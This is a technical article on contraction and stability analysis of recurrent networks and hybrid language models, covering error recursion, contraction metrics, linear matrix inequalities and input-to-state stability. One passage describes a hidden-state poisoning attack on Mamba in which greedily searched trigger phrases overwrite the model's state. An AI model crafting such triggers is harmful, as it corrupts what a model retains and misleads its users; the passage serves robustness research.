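# Contraction and Stability Analysis of Learned Recurrent Dynamics as a Safety Property

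## How an error travels through a learned recurrent state

A recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its latent state, from each step to the next. This vector holds everything the model retains about the past. If a bad sensor reading or a rounding error displaces it, the displacement carries into later updates, where it may fade, persist, or grow until the state has little to do with the inputs. Contraction and stability analysis is the part of control theory concerned with determining which of these will happen and, where possible, proving it. This matters for the safety of learned models because, if the state of a robot controller or a language model can drift away from its inputs, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good behaviour in operation.

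Some large language models now have recurrent states too. A standard transformer layer stores a cache that grows with the text, while a recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size instead. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma et al., 2026) studies three models that mix the two kinds of layer: Qwen-3.5, Nemotron-H and Kimi-Linear. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent.

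### The update

In general form the update is h_{t+1} = f(h_t, u_t), where h_t is the latent state at step t and u_t is the input, such as a word or a set of joint angles. The plainest trained example is the tanh network:

h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + V u_t + b)

W and V are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned vector. The function tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1.

The norm of a vector is its length, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The Jacobian of the update is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which describe how much each entry of the next state changes when an entry of the current state changes slightly. For the tanh network, the Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at the corresponding entry. That slope is 1 − h², where h is the entry's new value, so an entry at 0 passes on an error at full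 size and an entry at 0.9 passes on 19% of it. The Lipschitz constant L of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. Since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, L for this network is at most the norm of W.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a vector whose direction it preserves or reverses. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, repeated multiplication by one fixed matrix eventually shrinks every vector, but a single multiplication can still stretch one. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Measuring distance differently can remove this temporary growth, and much of contraction theory consists of finding a suitable measure.

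### Where the errors come from

An injected error is any displacement of the latent state from its intended value. Sensor noise is the familiar source. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network that infers what a robot arm is carrying from recent joint positions, velocities and torques. Noise in these readings shifts the inference, and therefore the torque predictions sent to the controller.

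Rounding is easier to overlook. Serving software often stores the state in a 16-bit format to save memory, which means rounding it after every token. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) found that this made an early version of the model give 37% longer answers on one coding benchmark, with almost no change in accuracy, and 2% longer answers on another. *Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) tested a coarser 16-bit format, bf16, on 590 competition mathematics problems, and the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. The lost answers all came from runs that hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and many runs at the limit were repeating themselves in exact loops.

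The model itself is a third source of error. A network trained to predict the next state of the world gets it slightly wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that in an open-loop rollout, where the model runs on its own predictions with no new observations, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction.

Inputs can also be outright wrong, by accident (a garbled document, a stuck sensor) or by design. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, looked for short phrases that overwrite the state of Mamba, a recurrent language model. They gave the model scientific abstracts, a trigger phrase, unrelated abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first batch. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seven triggers cut Mamba's score by 62% on average. Mamba was weak even without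 a trigger, scoring only 0.24, but SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed at or near 1 under the same triggers.

### The error recursion

Compare two runs on the same inputs. The nominal run follows the intended update f and has states h_t. The perturbed run follows the update that actually executes, g, with its rounding or its modelling mistakes, and has states p_t. Let e_t be the distance between p_t and h_t. Suppose that g and f never differ by more than ε at any state the perturbed run visits, and that f has Lipschitz constant L. Adding and subtracting f(p_t, u_t) splits the next error in two:

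e_{t+1} = ‖g(p_t, u_t) − f(h_t, u_t)‖

≤ ‖g(p_t, u_t) − f(p_t, u_t)‖ + ‖f(p_t, u_t) − f(h_t, u_t)‖

≤ ε + L e_t

The first term is the new error from this step, and the second is the old error, multiplied by at most L. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the inequality in this form for planning models. In *ATLAS* (2026), L is instead the Lipschitz constant of the learned model, and ε is that model's one-step error along the true path. This version is more practical because ε can be estimated from held-out recordings and L can be analyzed using the network's weights, whereas the Lipschitz constant of the real world is unknown.

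Applying the inequality T times gives the solution:

e_T ≤ L^T e_0 + ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{T−1})

For L = 1 the bracket is simply T. Otherwise it equals (L^T − 1)/(L − 1). With no initial error and ε = 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | about 1,380 |

When L is below 1, the error bound levels off at ε/(1 − L), however long the run. When L equals 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, and when L is above 1, it grows exponentially. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L is normally above 1 in control tasks such as robot manipulation with contact.

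These bounds can be too large to be informative. Two states of a 16-entry tanh network can never be more than 8 apart, so a bound of 11.6 adds no information. L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch an error in any direction. Errors may not grow even when L is above 1, because a typical error may never point in the direction that stretches most.

The error does level off in practice. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, rounded the weights and activations of Qwen3.8-27B to 4 bits and tracked the state in five of its recurrent layers. The error relative to the exact state was 13.0% at token 256 and 12.3% at token 32,768, so by token 256 the state was already forgetting old error about as fast as rounding added new error.

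The recursion also adds up the fresh errors as though they all pointed in the same direction. If they instead point in independent random directions, fifty errors of 0.01 with L = 1 add up to roughly 0.07 rather than 0.5. This is why the rounding rule matters so much. Rounding to the nearest value always moves a given number in the same direction, while stochastic rounding moves it up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number. When NVIDIA's engineers switched to stochastic rounding, the extra length on the coding benchmark disappeared. Weng and colleagues did the same in bf16, with no additional memory, and Qwen3.5-9B recovered to 87.6%.

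They also describe how rounding can stop part of the state from decaying. The bf16 format keeps 8 significant bits, so rounding to nearest discards any change smaller than about 0.2% of the stored value. If a component of the state should shrink by 0.1% per step and receives no input, it stays constant, and its effective decay factor is 1 instead of 0.999.

### Same inputs, different inputs, and feedback

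People use "stable" for the answers to three separate questions, and a model can pass one while failing another.

Suppose two copies of a model start from different states and receive the same inputs. The model is contracting if their distance at step t is at most K α^t times the initial distance, for some α below 1. The contraction rate α sets how fast this bound shrinks, and the overshoot constant K limits how large an error can get relative to its initial size. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, ran this comparison on small trained networks. They added random noise to the state at step 20, then fed the same inputs to the clean and noisy copies. The difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in a tanh network, but grew by orders of magnitude in a network whose gates depend only on the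 input. A one-layer network of the second type still maintained at least 90% accuracy on its task for 500 steps, after training on sequences of at most 60 steps. The distances between its states for different answers had grown along with the errors, and accuracy depends on the size of the error relative to those distances.

*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) bounds the effect of input errors on tanh-type updates when the starting state is unchanged. If the norm of W is at most ρ < 1 and the norm of V is at most M, an input error of size δ at step s displaces the state at a later step t by at most M ρ^{t−s−1} δ. If an error of this size occurs at every step, the total displacement is at most M δ/(1 − ρ), which is 10δ when ρ = 0.9 and M = 1. Contraction alone does not limit M, so Schulze and colleagues also cap their network's incremental gain, the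 largest ratio of the change in the output sequence to the change in the input sequence.

The attack on Mamba shows that strong contraction can itself be harmful. In Le Mercier and colleagues' analysis, a trigger works by pushing the update into a strongly contracting regime, where the old state decays geometrically with the length of the trigger and the trigger's own contribution replaces it. Two copies with different histories would converge after the same trigger, and this convergence is harmful because it erases the information those histories had left in the state.

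Errors that shrink when the inputs are fixed can grow when the outputs feed back and change later inputs. For example, in a single neuron with the update h_{t+1} = tanh(0.5 h_t + u_t), any error at least halves at every step if the inputs are fixed in advance. If the neuron's own output supplies the input, with u_t = 0.7 h_t, the update becomes tanh(1.2 h_t), although no weight inside the neuron has changed. Errors near zero then grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, and two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up at about 0.66 and −0.66.

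Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, studies a full-size tanh network that first receives an outside signal and then its own predictions of that signal. Even if the one-step error in training is very small, the network may settle into a fixed point or a cycle it never trained on once it runs on its own predictions. Error growth can also be correct behaviour. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) trained such networks on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Any small error grows exponentially in that system, so it must also do so in a faithful copy.

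A language model that generates text is also in this loop, since each token it produces becomes its next input. The flat 12 to 13% error in Qwen3.8-27B came from runs on identical inputs, which excluded this feedback. The same 4-bit model also generated answers of normal length, so feedback does not always do harm. But measurements on fixed inputs can mislead about its effects. For one pair of Nemotron models, Weng and colleagues ranked groups of recurrent units by how much rounding them disturbed predictions on a fixed text. Better rounding for the two worst groups did not fix the overlong answers, but better rounding for a different quarter of the units did. Agents that act on a world raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their loop runs through the environment.

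### Proofs and tests

Contraction must hold for every input sequence and every pair of starting states, but Chung and colleagues' experiment covers only the runs they sampled. Their measurements are good evidence about typical behaviour, but they cannot exclude a rare input on which the tanh network's errors grow.

Whether a rare failure can be ignored depends on who picks the inputs. An attacker needs only one input that causes the failure, and a failure rate averaged over random inputs gives little warning of it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^28 six-token phrases, so random tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Le Mercier and colleagues searched greedily instead, trying 1,000 random tokens for each position and keeping the best, which took about 6,000 evaluations per phrase. The best phrase left the state of Mamba's first block almost exactly parallel to the state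 the phrase produces on its own (a cosine similarity of 0.997), as though the earlier text had hardly been there.

A certificate closes that gap. It is a mathematical object whose validity proves a bound for every run in a stated region. But the bound must hold in the worst case, so it is often far looser than anything an experiment would show, and it applies only to the system in the theorem. Schulze and colleagues prove a bound on how much sensor noise can alter their torque predictions along a fixed motion, and they state that it does not establish stability once the predictions are used to control the arm. They also present their measured frequency responses as statistics that the theorem does not certify.

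### Where the tools come from

The oldest of these tools comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 dissertation on the stability of motion, which showed how to prove that a system settles without solving its equations, by finding a non-negative function of the state that decreases along every run. Contraction analysis, which compares two runs with each other instead of one run with a resting point, developed separately. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, traces it from Banach's fixed-point theorem through Demidovich and Krasovskii to Lohmiller and Slotine, whose 1998 paper gave control engineers its modern form. Around 2001, neural network researchers developed a closely related idea for reservoir computing, where the recurrent weights stay random and only the readout learns, so the designer needs some assurance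 that the untrained part will be stable. Herbert Jaeger proposed the echo state property, which *Echoes of the Past* (2025) defines as the existence of exactly one state history for any given input history. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (Singh and Raman, 2025) shows that this property is an instance of a control theory concept, input-to-state stability, for a contracting system.

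## Contraction and the metric in which distances shrink

Contraction is a property of pairs of runs. For two runs on the same inputs, with states a_t and b_t, Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, write the bound as

‖b_t − a_t‖ ≤ K α^t ‖b_0 − a_0‖

The same constants K > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 must work for all starting states and all input sequences.

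The definition doesn't restrict where the two runs go, so two copies of a contracting model will converge to the same behavior, but that behavior may be nonsense. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the example h_{t+1} = h_t/2 − t/2 − 1. The distance between any two runs halves at each step, and all runs go to minus infinity.

### From one step to all steps

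Checking the definition directly would require following every pair of runs forever, so contraction analysis replaces it with a condition on a single step.

Take two states that differ by a tiny displacement δ. One step later they differ by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the update. If J shortened every δ, the proof would be over, but trained networks rarely have such a J. The way out is to measure δ differently. A contraction metric attaches a symmetric matrix M(h) to each state h and takes √(δᵀ M(h) δ) as the length of a displacement δ at that state. When M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, state the condition for discrete time:

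Jᵀ M(h_{t+1}) J ⪯ α² M(h_t)

The sign ⪯ means that δᵀ(left side)δ is at most δᵀ(right side)δ for every vector δ. The left side gives the squared length of Jδ in the metric at the new state, and the right side gives α² times the squared length of δ in the metric at the old state. So every small displacement shrinks to at most α times its length, whatever the state and input. There must also be positive constants m_min and m_max such that m_min ‖δ‖² ≤ δᵀ M(h) δ ≤ m_max ‖δ‖² for every h and δ.

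The exponential bound follows in three steps.

1. Draw the straight line from a_0 to b_0 and start a run from every point on it, all with the same inputs. At step t the states of these runs form a curve from a_t to b_t.
2. Cut the curve into tiny pieces. Each piece is a small displacement, so one step of the model multiplies its length in the metric by at most α. The same then holds for the whole curve: if ℓ_t is its length in the metric, ℓ_{t+1} ≤ α ℓ_t, and therefore ℓ_t ≤ α^t ℓ_0.
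3. Return to ordinary distance. The starting line has ℓ_0 ≤ √m_max ‖b_0 − a_0‖. At step t the curve is at least as long as the straight line between its ends, so √m_min ‖b_t − a_t‖ ≤ ℓ_t.

Putting these together gives

‖b_t − a_t‖ ≤ √(m_max / m_min) α^t ‖b_0 − a_0‖

and the overshoot constant is K = √(m_max/m_min). In the metric, errors shrink from the very first step. K is the price of translating back into ordinary distance, and it is high when the metric gives some directions much more weight than others. For a constant M, the ratio m_max/m_min is the condition number of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Tran and colleagues' own proof ends without this factor, which is a slip. Their theorem survives, since it asserts only that some K exists.

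The argument fails without the lower limit m_min. For example, errors in h_{t+1} = 2h_t double at every step, but the shrinking metric M_t = 16^{−t} still satisfies the inequality with α = 1/2. The measured length falls only because the metric shrinks faster than the squared error grows.

The proof also uses the condition along whole curves, so if the condition holds only in some region of states, that region must contain the line segment between any two of its points, and no run that starts in the region may leave it. For a tanh network, the cube of states with all entries between −1 and 1 meets both requirements.

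Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the theorem with disturbances included. If every step adds a fresh error of at most ε, the distance at step t is at most

K α^t e_0 + K ε (1 − α^t)/(1 − α)

where e_0 is the initial distance. This is the error recursion again, with α in place of the Lipschitz constant and K in front. In the long run the error stays below Kε/(1 − α).

Tran and colleagues prove that every contracting update with continuous derivatives has a metric in which distances shrink at every step, so in principle a search for a metric can succeed for any such update. They define the squared length of δ as the sum of its squared ordinary lengths at the present step and all later ones. This sum is finite because the lengths fall exponentially, and it drops at every step because its first term disappears. But computing it requires knowing the future of every run, including the inputs still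 to come.

### The norm of W

In the simplest case M is the identity matrix, and the condition is that the spectral norm of J, its largest singular value, is at most α everywhere. For the tanh network, J = DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes. No slope exceeds 1, so the norm of J is at most ‖W‖. A tanh network is therefore contracting whenever ‖W‖ < 1, with α = ‖W‖ and K = 1. Any numerical library can compute ‖W‖ in one line of code.

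The inequality has to be strict. Tran and colleagues consider the update h/√(h² + 1), whose slope at zero is 1. All of its runs converge to zero, but the run that starts at 1 is at 1/√(t + 1) at step t, so after 99 steps it is still at 0.1. This decay is too slow to be bounded by a geometric rate α below 1. A single tanh neuron with a recurrent weight of 1 has the same problem.

For most networks, though, the test is far too strict. With K = 1, no error may grow in ordinary length at any step. For example, a tanh network of two neurons where W has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) fails the test because the norm of W is 5.16. But the second neuron receives nothing from the first, and any error in it shrinks to at most 0.9 of its size at each step. The first neuron picks up at most five times that error at each step, and its own error shrinks in the same way as the second's. Once the second neuron's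 error has faded, the first one's must fade too, so the network is contracting.

### Growth before decay

While both neurons are near zero, the slopes are close to 1 and a small error follows the matrix W itself. If it starts as (0, 1) in some small unit, then after t steps it is

(5t · 0.9^{t−1}, 0.9^t)

The error's length is 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, and it doesn't drop below its original size until step 55. Both eigenvalues of W are 0.9, which might suggest that only about a third of the error remains after ten steps. The factor t makes the error grow at first, because the second neuron keeps feeding the first long after the initial disturbance.

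Repeated errors have a larger effect. If rounding adds 0.0001 to the second neuron at every step, always in the same direction, that neuron's error settles at 0.001, as expected from the eigenvalue. But the first neuron's error settles at 0.05, 500 times the rounding error.

A suitable metric gives the second neuron more weight. Let M be diagonal with entries 1 and s², so that an error in the second neuron counts s times as much as an equal error in the first. In these units W has rows (0.9, 5/s) and (0, 0.9). As s grows, the troublesome entry vanishes and the norm approaches 0.9. But K equals s, so a faster guaranteed rate comes with a larger overshoot constant:

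| Chosen α | K | Bound at step 10 | Bound at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29 | 26 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 31 | 0.30 |
| 0.91 | 251 | 98 | 0.020 |
| Actual largest growth | | 19.4 | 0.015 |

All three bounds hold together, so an engineer can use whichever is lowest at the step that matters. No single bound is low at both early and late steps, and quoting α without K would make the last one look best.

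A large K also means that the proof may fail after a small change to the weights. If a change E is added to W, the factor by which distances shrink in a constant metric rises by at most K‖E‖. For the row with α = 0.95, the proof therefore still holds after any change with a norm below about 0.001. The matrix itself is about this fragile. If the 0 in its lower left corner becomes 0.002, one eigenvalue reaches 1 and errors near zero stop decaying. A little further training could change the weights by that much.

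### Stable at every step, unstable over time

When the update depends on the input, the Jacobian changes from step to step, and eigenvalues become still less informative. Let B be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let Bᵀ be its transpose, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have the double eigenvalue 0.5. Repeated on its own, either one roughly doubles an error at worst and then lets it fade. Now suppose that the input selects which matrix applies, and that the two alternate. Over two steps the error passes through the product

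BᵀB, with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25)

which has an eigenvalue of 4.49. An error in the corresponding direction grows about 4.5-fold every two steps and about 1,800-fold in ten. Someone who logged the eigenvalues at every step of this run would see 0.5 every time.

An ordinary tanh network can do this too, without an explicit switch. Let W have rows (0.9, 1.5) and (−1, −0.9). The eigenvalues of DW never exceed 0.9 in magnitude, whatever the tanh slopes in D. But a strong input can saturate one neuron, making its slope nearly zero, while holding the other near zero, where its slope is 1. If the inputs saturate the first neuron at one step and the second at the next, an error of (1, 0) becomes (0, −1) and then (−1.5, 0). The error grows by half every two steps for as long as the pattern continues and the error stays small. An attacker could choose inputs that sustain this pattern, which random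 inputs are unlikely to do.

Blending two stable updates can also produce an unstable one. Manchester and colleagues take one matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25, so a gate that blends the two updates would be unstable halfway between them.

A common metric, meaning a single M in which every possible Jacobian shrinks distances by a factor of α, rules out all of these failures. Any sequence of t Jacobians then shrinks distances by α^t, whatever order the inputs put them in. The average of two such Jacobians also shrinks distances in M, so blends are safe too. B and Bᵀ have no common metric, because their product makes some errors grow. B needs a metric that gives more weight to the second entry, and Bᵀ needs one that gives more weight to the first.

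### Constant, diagonal and state-dependent metrics

A constant metric uses the same M at every state, which is equivalent to a fixed linear change of coordinates. The distance between two states is then the length of their difference in the new coordinates, so the proof does not need curves.

If M is also diagonal, the change of coordinates only rescales each neuron. This suits networks with entrywise activations, because their matrix D of slopes is diagonal too. The order of rescaling and multiplying by D then does not matter, and the network contracts if the rescaled W has norm below 1. This is why the metric in the table works for the tanh network as well as for its matrix. Control theorists call W Schur diagonally stable when such a rescaling exists. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, show that this is equivalent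 to the standard matrix test for activations with slopes anywhere between −1 and 1. The test is stricter than necessary for tanh because it also covers decreasing activations, which few networks use.

A system can contract in a state-dependent metric even if errors grow in some regions, provided that runs pass through those regions without staying. For example, the single neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(1.5h_t + u_t), with the input fixed at u_t = 1, has a slope of 1.5 at h = −2/3, so small errors grow there. A constant metric cannot help, because in one dimension it only changes the units and leaves the slope the same. A state-dependent metric can, because every run soon approaches a resting point near 0.98, where the slope is tiny. A small error at h = −1 grows to 1.18 times its original size after one step and 1.61 times after two, then shrinks to 0.48 times after three and 0.03 times after four.

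In Tran and colleagues' construction, the metric M(h) is 1 plus the sum of the squares of the factors by which a small error at h has grown at each later step. Over the interval from −1 to 1, M(h) ranges from about 1 to about 5.4. That gives K of about 2.3 and α of about 0.9, so the neuron contracts. This result depends on the input. With u_t = 0, the same neuron has two stable resting points, near 0.86 and −0.86, and runs that settle at different points do not converge.

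Finding a state-dependent metric for a larger network is much harder because the unknown is a matrix-valued function and the condition must hold at every state. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe sum-of-squares searches, which prove that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. These searches need polynomial or rational dynamics, and the problem size grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions. One can instead train a neural network to output M(h), but the condition then needs a separate proof.

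### Distances that are not Euclidean

Every length so far has been a square root of a sum of squares. Contraction can also be defined with other norms, some of which are easier to compute with. The weighted ℓ∞ norm divides each entry of an error by a positive weight w_i and takes the largest magnitude. A weighted ℓ1 norm adds up the magnitudes of the weighted entries.

For the tanh network the ℓ∞ test is short. Distances shrink by α in this norm if, for every neuron i,

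Σ_j |W_ij| w_j ≤ α w_i

For a given α these inequalities are linear in the weights, so a linear program can find suitable weights if they exist. They exist for some α below 1 exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix of magnitudes |W_ij| are below 1 in magnitude. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), the weights 100 and 1 give α = 0.95.

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2025) analyzes models including dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + u), where Φ applies the activations. Its test for this model replaces the off-diagonal entries of A with their absolute values and leaves the diagonal unchanged, because a neuron that inhibits itself does not endanger stability in continuous time. The network contracts if every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has real part below 1. The result also holds for the discrete update x + η(−x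 + Φ(Ax + u)) when the step size η is small enough. It does not directly cover the plain tanh network, which replaces its whole state at each step.

If each of n neurons has an activation slope between two limits, the possible slope combinations fill a box with 2^n corners, or about 10^30 for 100 neurons. A general search for a common metric has to account for all of them. *Non-Euclidean Contractivity of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2022) reduces this computation by proving formulas for the weighted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms in which the worst case depends on only two corners. A network certified this way also remains contracting after connections or whole neurons are pruned.

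These norms are fast to compute, but they ignore most of the signs in the weight matrix. Davydov and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix that has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). If W is 0.6 times this matrix, its spectral norm is 0.85, so the tanh network contracts by the simplest test. But the matrix of absolute values of W's entries has an eigenvalue of 1.2, so no choice of weights in the ℓ∞ norm makes the ℓ∞ test succeed. Each test can succeed where the other fails, and both take little computation, so it makes sense to run both.

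### Finding a constant metric with a linear matrix inequality

A more powerful test searches over all constant metrics, diagonal or not, and also uses the fact that tanh never decreases. This test is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite or, as here, to have no negative eigenvalue. Standard solvers can find unknowns that satisfy the LMI or report that none exist.

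Compare two runs of h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + V u_t + b) with the same input. Let Δ be the difference between their states now and w the difference one step later. The input and b cancel, so the arguments of tanh differ by v = WΔ. Each w_i has the same sign as v_i, or is zero, and is no larger in magnitude, because tanh has slopes between 0 and 1. Hence

w_i (v_i − w_i) ≥ 0

for every neuron. Multiply each of these inequalities by a positive number q_i and add them up. With Q as the diagonal matrix of the q_i, the sum reads

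wᵀ Q (WΔ − w) ≥ 0

The goal is to show that wᵀMw ≤ α² ΔᵀMΔ, which is contraction in the metric M. It is enough to find M and Q such that

wᵀMw − α² ΔᵀMΔ + 2wᵀQ(WΔ − w) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δ and w, related or not. For any real pair of runs the last term is at least zero, so dropping it leaves the inequality true and gives the goal. The point of the extra term is that it makes tanh disappear. What remains is a quadratic expression in Δ and w, and it is never positive exactly when the matrix with block rows

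(α²M, −WᵀQ) and (−QW, 2Q − M)

has no negative eigenvalue.

*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for such networks. The condition is linear in M and Q when W and α are fixed, so a program can start with α just below 1, solve for M and Q, and lower α until the solver fails. The derivation does not use the activation's derivative, so it also covers ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a kink at zero.

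The earlier tests are special cases. Setting M and Q both to the identity turns the LMI into ‖W‖ ≤ α, and setting M = Q for any positive diagonal matrix gives the diagonal test. A small example shows how much the general version can add. Let W have rows (0.5, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.5). Its norm is 1.1, so the simplest test fails, and so does the ℓ∞ test with any weights. Every diagonal metric also fails, because flipping the sign of the second row gives a matrix with eigenvalue 1.1. Both matrices have the same norm in any diagonal metric, and that norm is at least 1.1.

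The LMI holds with Q equal to the identity and M with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which proves contraction with α = 0.61. The eigenvalues of M are 1.8 and 0.2, so K = 3. The off-diagonal 0.8 gives more weight to errors in which the two neurons move together than to errors in which they move apart, and W turns the first kind into the second. This reduces the measured error only because a tanh slope is never negative. A slope of −1 in one neuron would turn the errors back into the first kind. With only two neurons, the four corners of the slope box can also be checked directly in the same metric. This gives α = 0.60, so the LMI is only slightly conservative here.

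If the solver finds no solution, the network may still be contracting. The LMI allows only constant metrics and requires the inequality to hold even for pairs Δ and w that no run could produce. It also covers every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, not just tanh. The LMI can therefore be infeasible for a network that contracts because, for example, its inputs always keep some neurons close to saturation.

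The other limit is size, because a full M for 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 unknowns, compared with 1,000 weights in the linear program for the ℓ∞ norm. Gokhale and colleagues also show how to search over W at the same time. The product QW is not linear when both Q and W are unknown, but replacing it with a single unknown S restores linearity, and W is then Q⁻¹S. Methods that build contracting networks by design start from substitutions like this.

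The slope inequality also applies to networks with several layers per update. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) stacks the activations of all layers into one vector, arranges the weights between layers as blocks of one matrix, and applies the inequality to the whole stack. Manchester and colleagues use the inequality for models in which a linear recurrence runs alongside the activations. When the nonlinear part is absent, their LMI reduces to the exact stability test for linear systems, so it certifies every stable linear model.

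## Lyapunov stability, input-to-state stability and incremental stability

Contraction compares two runs of a model, whereas much of stability theory compares a single run with a fixed target or a bound. Researchers have proved all of these properties for recurrent networks and call them all stability, but the guarantees for an injected error differ a great deal.

### One target

Hold the input at a constant value u, and let h* be a resting point, meaning a state that the update leaves unchanged. A Lyapunov function for h* is a continuous function V that is zero at h*, positive at every other state, and lower after each step than before it:

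V(f(h, u)) < V(h) for every h other than h*

If V also grows without bound as h moves away from h*, every run converges to h*. For the neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(0.5h_t), V(h) = h² qualifies because each step at least halves |h|, which cuts V to a quarter or less of its previous value.

An injected error raises V, and later steps lower it until the state returns to h*. If the inequality holds only in some region, recovery also requires that the error leave the state at a point from which its trajectory stays in that region.

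The proof covers only one input value. For the neuron tanh(1.5h_t + u_t), a Lyapunov function found at u_t = 1 does not apply at u_t = 0, where the neuron has two stable resting points. A model in use receives a new input at nearly every step, so it rarely has a resting point.

### A bound set by the inputs

Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989 to deal with changing inputs. A model is ISS if, for every starting state and every input sequence,

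‖h_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0‖, t) + γ(max ‖u_s‖)

where the maximum runs over the inputs so far. The function β increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as t grows. The function γ increases from γ(0) = 0. For h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + u_t, the bound is 0.5^t |h_0| + 2 max |u_s|. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* presents the property as the nonlinear counterpart of a finite gain in a linear system.

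Nonlinear systems need a separate definition of input-to-state stability because stability at zero input does not guarantee that the state stays bounded under other bounded inputs. Take h_{t+1} = (0.5 + u_t) h_t. With zero input, the state halves at every step, and h² is a Lyapunov function. With u_t = 1, any nonzero state grows by half at every step, without limit. The input multiplies the state in this example, as it does at the gates of a gated network.

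Under ISS, the state just after an injected error can be treated as a new initial state. Its effect fades, and the perturbed run ends up within γ of zero. The nominal run ends up in the same ball, so the two are eventually at most 2γ apart. This bound depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for an error of 0.001 as for an error of 1,000. ISS therefore rules out the state growing without bound, but it does not show that the model recovers from an error, however small.

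### Two runs

Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, carried the ISS framework over to the stability of runs with respect to one another. A model is incrementally stable if any two runs a_t and b_t on the same inputs satisfy

‖a_t − b_t‖ ≤ β(‖a_0 − b_0‖, t)

It is incrementally ISS if, when the runs receive different inputs u_t and v_t,

‖a_t − b_t‖ ≤ β(‖a_0 − b_0‖, t) + γ(max ‖u_s − v_s‖)

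This is the guarantee one would want, because a single displacement of the state, however large, fades completely, and the effect of a persistent input error shrinks with the error.

The corresponding Lyapunov function V(a, b) takes two states and is zero only when they coincide. Over one step, it falls by an amount that depends on the distance between the states, less a term that depends on the difference between their inputs. Bayer, Bürger and Allgöwer established this framework for discrete-time systems, such as recurrent networks, in *Discrete-time Incremental ISS*.

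D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a class of recurrent neural networks*, use V(a, b) = (a − b)ᵀP(a − b) for updates that apply an activation to Ah_t + Bu_t, such as the tanh network's. If every neuron has a tanh activation, P must be diagonal, and the condition is the diagonal test for contraction. Many models also store plain copies of past inputs and outputs. These copies pass through no activation, so P may have off-diagonal entries for them, which makes the test easier to pass.

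### Which property implies which

Tran and colleagues prove that, for updates with continuous derivatives, contraction is incremental stability with an exponential rate. Contraction in a constant metric also gives incremental input-to-state stability if a difference in inputs has a limited effect on each step, because that effect plays the same role as the new error added at each step of the error recursion.

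The converse fails because β may decay more slowly than any exponential, as it does for the update h/√(h² + 1).

Incremental ISS implies ISS when zero is an equilibrium at zero input. If b_t is the run that stays at zero, the distance between the runs is the size of a_t, and the incremental inequality becomes the ISS inequality. Without such a bounded reference run, the implication can fail, because two runs can converge to each other while both go to infinity.

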